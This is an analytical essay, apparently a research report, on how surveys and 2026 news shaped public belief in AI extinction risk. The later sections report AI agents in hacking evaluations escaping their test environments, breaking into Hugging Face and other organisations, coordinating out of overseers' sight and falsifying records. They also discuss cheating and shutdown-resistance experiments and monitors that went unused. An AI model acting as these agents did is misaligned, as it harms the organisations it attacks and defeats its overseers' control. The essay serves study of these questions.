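A few headlines are a weak treatment, and an hour of argument might change beliefs more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because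 they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

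Most people's estimates didn't change. Of the 35 people who chose a different range afterwards, 29 moved up and six moved down. People who said they had known little about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
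| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before and also moved up.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, though they call the evidence tentative. Only two experts moved down, and if everyone in the room had the same 7 per cent chance of doing so, at least two of the ten experts would move down about 15 per cent of the time. No expert moved up, which is harder to attribute to chance because it would happen only about 2 per cent of the time at the audience's overall rate. The experts were therefore probably harder to persuade, as experts were in Field's reading experiment, but there is little reason to think the talk made them less worried.

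The relation with familiarity has another possible explanation, because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard several persuasive new arguments might well conclude that they had known only "a little" before, while people who heard nothing persuasive might feel they had already known it all.

A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The whole audience heard a speaker argue for a high number and then answered the same question again, so some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. Anonymous polling reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The audience had also chosen to attend, and started with an average estimate of about 50 per cent, compared with 16 per cent among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Forty people completed only the first survey. If none of them changed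 their minds, the average increase was 4.4 points across everyone who took the first survey, compared with 6.4 points among those who took both.

Soares was also the speaker and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in a positive result. The figures could still be accurate, and the paper discloses most of these limits. The study is best read as showing that some newcomers raise their estimates after hearing the case in person, but it can't establish how much of the rise came from the arguments.

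A larger experiment by AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of researchers, had a smaller effect. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary, about 570 people read arguments for AI risk. With no counterarguments, their estimates of existential risk rose by an average of 1.3 per cent. When counterarguments were included, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The answers and the size of the changes also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button. If the summary is accurate, some of the differences between the results of studies on extinction beliefs could come from how people were asked to answer.

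Both studies tested how well arguments that AI risks catastrophe persuade people that it does. Neither provides good evidence on whether changing someone's belief in one claim changes their belief in the others. Even the rise in support for making AI risk a priority may have come directly from hearing Soares describe the problem as urgent.

### Changing the date

Some people doubt AI danger mainly because it seems far off, so an earlier forecast might worry them more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that human-level AI could arrive by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but hardly changed their views on when jobs would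 disappear or their support for retraining or a basic income.

ScienceBlog reports that, surprisingly, the 2060 forecast produced more worry about job loss on one measure than the earlier dates did. People may have found a forecast of human-level AI within two years too extreme to take seriously. In that case, a more alarming claim can have less effect because it makes its source less credible, as in the trust model. Readers in 2026 might respond differently to a short timeline, since they have seen two more years of progress.

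This experiment separates doubt about timing from policy preferences, but losing one's job is very different from serious harm to humanity. A person could expect human-level AI next year and still think it would be safe.

### Making a system seem to act on its own

The closest thing to an experiment on the attribution claim comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 1,897 participants to find out which features of AI make people suspect that powerful people are secretly using it against the public or that AI itself is trying to control humanity.

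The first study was a survey of 300 Americans. Those who thought AI more autonomous worried more about what it would do to society (a correlation of 0.28), but those who thought it more intelligent did not (0.05). This fits the views of some experts, who expect very capable AI and aren't afraid of it. The survey result suggests that evidence of capability may frighten people less than evidence that a system acts without instructions.

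The other three studies were experiments. Participants read about a fictional shopping assistant called ShopWise or a banking chatbot called ChatBanker. Half read that it needed users' instructions or information, and half that it didn't. The researchers also varied whether the system served its users' interests or those of the company behind it. They then used seven-point scales to measure participants' belief in conspiracies and their worry that something bad would happen to society because of technology like this.

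| Outcome | Shopping app, US | Banking app, US | Shopping app, US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in perceived autonomy | 1.44 | 0.52 | 1.93 |
| Rise in conspiracy belief when more autonomous | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Rise in worry about society when more autonomous | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Rise in worry about society when serving the company | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Describing a system as more autonomous made people more worried about society. Their worry rose by an average of about 0.46 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation, across the three experiments, weighted by precision. The rise in the banking experiment was too small to distinguish from chance, probably because its description barely made the chatbot seem more autonomous.

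People seem to find a system more threatening if they think it acts on its own. This is some evidence that belief about the source of a danger affects belief in the danger. But the texts may have given readers reasons to believe both that the system acts on its own and that it is threatening. Zhao and colleagues say they presented the threat from autonomy through privacy, and a shopping app that collects information without being asked is alarming even to someone with no general view of autonomous AI. The climate consensus message had the same problem.

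The last row of the table shows that learning a system served its company's interests also made people worry more, and in two of the experiments this had a larger effect than autonomy did. Many people evidently don't find AI reassuring just because a company controls it, so blaming a company for an incident might raise their fear of AI.

In the survey, people who suspected powerful humans of plotting with AI usually suspected AI as well. The two beliefs correlated at 0.78, and Zhao and colleagues treated them as a single attitude. That correlation is much higher than those between climate doubts in the British survey, partly because each belief score combines five questions and so contains less random error. Still, the correlation is a reason to doubt that the public sharply separates misuse of AI from AI acting on its own, even though 85 per cent of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll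 said which worried them more.

None of this is evidence about extinction. Belief in a conspiracy theory about a shopping app is also an odd measure of belief in a real danger. Some of the statements, such as the claim that companies use AI to monitor people, are partly true, so agreeing with them isn't necessarily irrational. "Worry" could have risen because the harm seemed worse, more likely or easier to imagine.

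### What makes people act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI risk would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Campaigners need to know this, but it is a different question from which warnings people believe. The researchers want the public to demand AI regulation, and they work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues.

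The researchers tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages, so they saw each of the 18 messages about three times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

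This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, which stops them from rating everything highly but also means the scores are only relative. Someone who would protest after reading any of the 18 messages could make the same choices as someone who would ignore them all. The results therefore can't show that the extinction messages had no effect, or that anyone who liked the jobs messages would sign anything. A theme's score also depends heavily on its three messages. One strange message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt "what's even real anymore", lowered the score for the mental health theme.

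Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction with psychological theories, including the idea that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. They concede that they have no direct evidence of this happening with AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the strongest version of the idea, because their participants became more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe after reading about one.

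A simpler explanation is that people can believe in a danger, and even worry about it, without thinking they can do anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The two concerns were therefore about equally common, but messages about jobs were much better at making Americans want to act. The comparison is rough because the polls used different questions and covered different countries.

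Their strategy also doesn't depend on evidence transfer. They hope that people who want companies to test chatbots because of harm to children will support rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, whether or not they believe that risk is real. That may be good politics, but if it works, growing support for regulation will be poor evidence that the public now accepts the severity claim.

### Testing the missing link

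None of the experiments above tested whether changing people's beliefs about whether a system or its set-up caused some harm affects how likely they think extinction is. This is the pair of beliefs that matters most when people argue about the cause of an AI incident.

One could test this by giving everyone the same account of an AI break-in. A random half would read that investigators traced it to the model's own conduct, and the other half that they traced it to disabled safeguards. Suppose the two versions left belief in the attribution claim 20 points apart but belief in the existence claim the same. With the worked model's probabilities, belief in catastrophe should then differ by

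0.20 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.03, or 3 points.

If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, compared with more than 6,000 for the test of transfer from existence to severity. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment was already large enough. Researchers should first ask people whether they fear misuse and carelessness more than AI acting alone. Those who do will probably respond in the opposite direction, so averaging their answers with everyone else's could hide the effect.

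The table shows which claim each study's texts were mainly about and what happened to belief in each claim. Present harms and worry about society stand in for the existence claim, although neither matches it perfectly. A dash means no result is available.

| Study | Claim the texts addressed | Existence | Attribution | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, catastrophe headlines | Severity | No consistent change | – | Rose |
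| Hoes and Gilardi, present-harm headlines | Existence | Measured, no estimate reported | – | Measured, no estimate reported |
| Kestin and Soares | Severity | – | – | Rose, but no control group |
| AI Impacts | Severity | – | – | Rose slightly without counterarguments |
| Field, readings | Severity | – | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Zhao and colleagues | Attribution | Worry about society rose | System seemed more autonomous | – |
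| Menon and Zhang | None (timing) | Worry about jobs rose slightly | – | – |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Several, compared for their power to prompt action | – | – | – |

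## Disputed causes and public opinion after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, news outlets reported real AI incidents and several competing explanations for them, though who heard what was not randomised as it would be in an experiment. By the end of August, it was hard to deny that AI agents sometimes take serious unauthorised actions, but people still argued about why.

### What the companies disclosed

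In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

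OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

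Other developers soon had similar cases to report. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Meta confirmed a case in August. In the same week, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had misbehaved in its own tests, as Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that the models had come to be on the internet in different ways:

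| Developer or tester | How the models reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | They broke out of the test environment | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Testers gave them access by mistake | Entered three organisations' systems |
| OpenAI, second case | Testers gave them access by mistake | Used credentials they found to operate a real website |
| Meta | Testers gave them access by mistake | Exploited a security flaw in another company's service |
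| AI Security Institute | Testers gave them access on purpose | Invented identities to get malicious code into a public software project |

The developers themselves reported or confirmed these actions, so the basic facts are not seriously disputed. But those facts establish something narrower than the existence claim. The agents did things that would probably be crimes if a person did them, though the known damage was modest.

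### Why several explanations can be right

People have offered three main explanations for the Hugging Face break-in: the model's own behaviour, a faulty test, and safeguards that OpenAI had reduced on purpose. OpenAI partly accepts all three.

There is good evidence that the test contributed. It contained 898 hacking tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents who began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had included by accident.

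The missing safeguards mattered too. OpenAI ran the test without the protections used in its public products, to find out what the models could do. It later found that using the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. The company says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Human error also contributed. Staff had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

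But OpenAI ran several models in the same test, and one unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack. A fault in the test can't by itself explain why that model did so much more than the others. However, the agents most responsible also used an unusually large amount of reasoning effort, which may be partly due to their settings, so the models may not have been tested under the same conditions.

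The shares of blame that different causes deserve need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that 5 per cent of this model's agents attack outside systems when safeguards are low, and 0.05 per cent do when safeguards are high. Suppose also that 0.05 per cent of a less persistent model's agents attack when safeguards are low. Either restoring the safeguards or switching to the less persistent model would then prevent 99 per cent of the attacks. Two people could therefore correctly blame different causes for nearly all of the harm, one the low safeguards and the other the model.

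The same invented figures show why a hundredfold reduction might not be very reassuring. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Out of 20,000 agents, 1,000 would attack with low safeguards, and 10 would still attack with high ones.

People also learned more about the agents' reasoning over the summer. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered their actions to be cheating and were just completing a task. A month later, Wijk and colleagues described agents that acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. OpenAI published the reasoning of other agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part. This later evidence makes it harder to argue that the agents could not tell where their task ended. However, the investigators had so many transcripts that they left much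 of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

Training is part of the explanation. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that the training then reinforced them. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate what "motives" are behind such incidents and how training produces them. Nobody has yet answered these questions for the Hugging Face case. If training is to blame, this supports the attribution claim, because the danger still comes from what a particular system has learned to do.

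Comparing the incidents helps narrow down the causes. Accidental internet access can't explain the AI Security Institute's case, because its testers allowed access deliberately. A lack of safety training can't explain it either, because the models had been through safety training, according to Transformer. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic's models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. That may explain those three incidents, but at one point an agent in the Institute's tests continued after identifying the website as real in its reasoning.

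Still, all of these cases happened in tests of hacking ability, so they give little idea of how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary work. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs, which works out to about one incident in every 47,000. That rate doesn't help much either, because the models may have had no internet access in most runs, and so no opportunity to break into anything real.

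### What people concluded from the cause

Some experts who agreed about the cause drew different conclusions about the danger. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, collected in July, Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London emphasised that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. He thought the general concern was "somewhat misplaced" and that the real story was the company's failure to contain its own test. Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford, also blamed the missing safeguards and denied that the AI had gone rogue. But he said openly released models are the bigger worry, because anyone who downloads one may be able to remove its safety features.

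Blaming the safeguards made Gkoutzis less concerned and shifted Soltan's concern elsewhere. The worked model allows for both reactions, because a person's fear of catastrophe after such news depends on how severe they think the danger is when it doesn't come from the systems.

A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) takes a similar position to Soltan's but goes further. It calls misconfigured tests "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and treats them as a reason to expect worse, warning that the same gaps could let a more capable model compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems.

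Critics also suspected that OpenAI favored one explanation out of self-interest. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says the company neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the break-in. In her view, talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, found OpenAI's description of the failure more revealing than the models' behavior, because the company's first disclosure presented the failure as neither negligence nor a badly configured test.

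This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which explanation is true, and companies can also benefit from the opposite explanation. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributes its model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its models' internet access to a "configuration error". Those explanations draw attention away from the model. But Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible.

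In September, commentators disagreed about describing the agents in human terms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold METR's findings as the rise and fall of three agent "civilizations". Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objection that agents follow their code as water runs down a slope. The economist Christian Catalini thought Patel's story hid the real cause, which was training. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had helped Patel, agreed that the agents aren't human but said it is extremely hard to describe the incident without such language.

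Seth may be right about the agents' minds, but the attribution claim can be true even if they have no intentions. His objection matters more to claims about severity, if readers come to fear extinction because of a vivid story in which the agents have ambitions that the evidence doesn't support.

Rao, in an AI-assisted newsletter essay, distinguishes three kinds of autonomy. The agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate goal. Some arguments for catastrophe don't require an invented goal, since a system could also do enormous damage pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

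### The earlier dispute over laboratory tests

AI researchers had already had a version of this argument. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticised experiments on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. Its authors all worked at the UK's AI Security Institute.

"Lessons from a Chimp" compared experiments on deceptive behaviour in AI models to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported that apes had signed impressive sentences, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. In AI experiments, it can be similarly unclear whether apparently deceptive behaviour comes from the model or from whoever designed the experiment.

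One of their examples is a famous story about GPT-4, which supposedly tried to hire a worker online and deceive them into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website, and had also browsed the web on the model's behalf. They make four general criticisms:

- Much of the evidence is anecdotal.
- Many studies lack hypotheses or control conditions.
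- Researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming.
- They often describe results in exaggerated terms, as if models had beliefs and wishes.

Shutdown experiments show the second criticism most clearly. A researcher tells a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to switch itself off. If the model sometimes keeps going, the cause could be resistance to human control or simply the conflict between the instructions. The model might waver just as much between two contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend. Without that comparison as a control, the experiment can't show whether shutdown has anything to do with the result.

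Summerfield and colleagues accepted some of the evidence, including that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the position in 74 per cent of games. They also said they were not denying that AI systems may be scheming or could pose an existential risk. They are an example of people who doubt the evidence for one claim without rejecting the others.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised experiments welcomed the paper and agreed that controls are essential for measuring how often a model misbehaves. They matter less for testing a claim such as "this model always follows its rules", which one counterexample can disprove. The researcher also defended words like "believe" and "want". If a model is playing a character, those words may describe the character accurately, and the character is what users deal with. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations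 broken?* adds that the weaknesses are not unique to safety research. It describes a review of 445 AI tests in many fields, which found that papers often failed to define their concepts and claimed more than their evidence supported.

The 2026 incidents weaken some of these criticisms. Nobody at OpenAI had written a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues counted behaviour across about 1,300 transcripts instead of picking out striking examples, and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI's later test with and without its usual protections is the kind of controlled comparison Summerfield and colleagues had asked for.

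Other criticisms still apply. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, so some of their actions followed instructions. The test had also set the pass mark they were pursuing, and it is unclear whether wanting to pass by cheating counts as a "misaligned goal".

There is little sign that either side has changed its mind. Summerfield and colleagues don't seem to have responded publicly to the incidents. Their institute said of its own tests in August that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". That phrase addresses one of the paper's main objections, but the institute's statement may not represent the views of every researcher there. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which ran some of the criticised tests, told Scientific American that people should take the behaviour "extremely seriously", but also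 that the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable. Both statements are consistent with what each side thought in 2025.

### Did public opinion change?

Polls that asked the same question before and after would help show whether the incidents affected public opinion. Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. According to The Straits Times, 36 per cent said so in August and 39 per cent in September, the highest figure so far. In September, 11 per cent called the effect positive.

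This rise of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was the same size, and both were simple random samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, or 3.8 points either way, so the real change could be from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 6.8. If opinion hadn't changed, two such polls would still differ by at least 3 points about 12 per cent of the time. Pollsters would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 3-point rise.

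September's figure was the highest so far, but this is weaker evidence of a change in opinion than it seems. If Reuters and Ipsos asked the question every month from March, they had seven readings, and the last would have a one-in-seven chance of being the highest even if opinion had not changed.

A more basic problem with using these two polls is that both came after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. The rise from August to September therefore can't include people's first reaction to the news. At most, it could reflect later developments such as METR's report, which, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, brought the story back to public attention at the end of August.

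The Economist/YouGov polls don't settle the matter. YouGov's headline for its September results was about rapidly rising concern, but many of the year's best-known figures can't show a trend because they come from different questions. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in AI. In May, 71 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 51 per cent were pessimistic about its effects on society, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). A reader who treated these three figures as a trend might conclude that distrust rose and then fell.

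Some older series do use the same wording each time:

| Question | Results | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026, 39% in September | Existence, loosely |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac) | 56% in April 2025, 70% in March 2026 | None |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Gallup) | 73% in 2025, 79% in 2026 | None |
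| Concern that AI will end humanity (YouGov, liberals only) | 42%, rising to 61% | Severity |

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that at least one worry about AI was growing well before July. Its figures rose by about 1.2 points a month, and Gallup's yearly results by about half a point. If the share who see a negative effect on society was rising at the faster rate, it would have gone up by 3 points in two and a half months without any incident.

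None of these series measures the attribution claim. Even the Reuters/Ipsos question is a poor measure of the existence claim, because it is about AI's effect now. A person might call that effect negative because of noisy data centres or lost jobs, without ever having thought about AI agents. A much larger rise in this series would therefore still not show what people had come to believe.

### Other events in the same weeks

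Even a large and certain rise could have had causes other than the incidents. The Anthropic researcher's resignation and Amodei's essay calling for slower development came between the two Reuters/Ipsos polls. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and other industry leaders supported a slowdown. In the September poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the calls for a slowdown. The campaign for the November midterm elections was also under way, and data centres were a local issue.

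Suppose the incidents raised the share of people who see a negative effect by 2 points, the extinction warnings raised it by 2, and campaign messages about AI's benefits lowered it by 1. Polls would show a 3-point rise, the same as if the incidents alone had caused it.

Comparing people who followed the incidents with people who didn't would not solve this. Those who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, just as people who already believed in climate change were more likely to blame it for floods.

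A survey already under way when news breaks can better isolate the effect of that news. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 Americans the same questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July, including what effect they expect AI to have on the country over the next ten years. If interviews continued after 21 July, researchers could compare people who answered just before OpenAI's disclosure with those who answered just after it. Few other events would have had time to affect the answers, although people who answer late may differ from those who answer early.

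Annenberg's two surveys also show how samples can differ. In the first, 22 per cent of respondents said they used AI almost every day, compared with 16 per cent in the second. The drop is too large to be chance, and it seems unlikely that so many people gave up a daily habit within a few months. If the second survey reached fewer frequent users, it would probably have found more negative opinions of AI without anyone changing their mind.

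### A panel that could have shown transfer

Interviewing the same people repeatedly avoids that problem and reduces sampling error. If people's answers in August and September had correlated at 0.7, a panel of 1,277 would have reduced the margin of error on the Reuters/Ipsos change from 3.8 points to about 2.1. A 3-point rise would then have been hard to dismiss as chance.

To study evidence transfer, a panel would have to ask each time how likely people think each of the three claims is. It should also ask two conditional questions before anything happens: how likely would a catastrophe be if the danger came from the systems themselves, and how likely if it came only from users or faulty set-ups? With those answers, researchers can predict how much each person's belief in the severity claim should change:

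change in P(S) = change in P(A) × P(S | A) + change in P(E and not A) × P(S | E, not A)

If news of a break-in raises P(E) from 0.60 to 0.80 and P(A) from 0.30 to 0.35 for the person in the worked model, their probability that the danger is real but comes from elsewhere rises from 0.30 to 0.45. Their belief in catastrophe should then rise by 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0175, or about 2 percentage points. It should rise by 5.5 points for someone who sets P(S | E, not A) at 0.3 instead of 0.05 but agrees about everything else.

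Researchers could compare these predictions with what people said afterwards. If belief in catastrophe rose most among the people for whom the formula predicted the largest rise, that would be good evidence of transfer. If it stayed the same although the other two beliefs had changed, people were probably not connecting the claims. Random error in the answers would make the relation between predicted and reported changes look weaker than it is, so researchers should ask each question in more than one form. They should also repeat the conditional questions, because an incident may change those beliefs too. Each round should include some new respondents, in case the first interview made people pay more attention to AI news.

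Researchers could usefully have interviewed a panel in three waves that summer, in early July, mid-August and the first days of September. Between the first two waves, people learned that AI agents had broken into real systems. Between the second and third, METR and OpenAI published most of what is known about the agents' reasoning and the missing safeguards. This evidence was mainly about the cause, and it came before the resignation and Amodei's essay. In the last wave, researchers could also have shown a random half of the panel a short summary of METR's findings before interviewing them, which would have separated the effect of those findings from that of other news.
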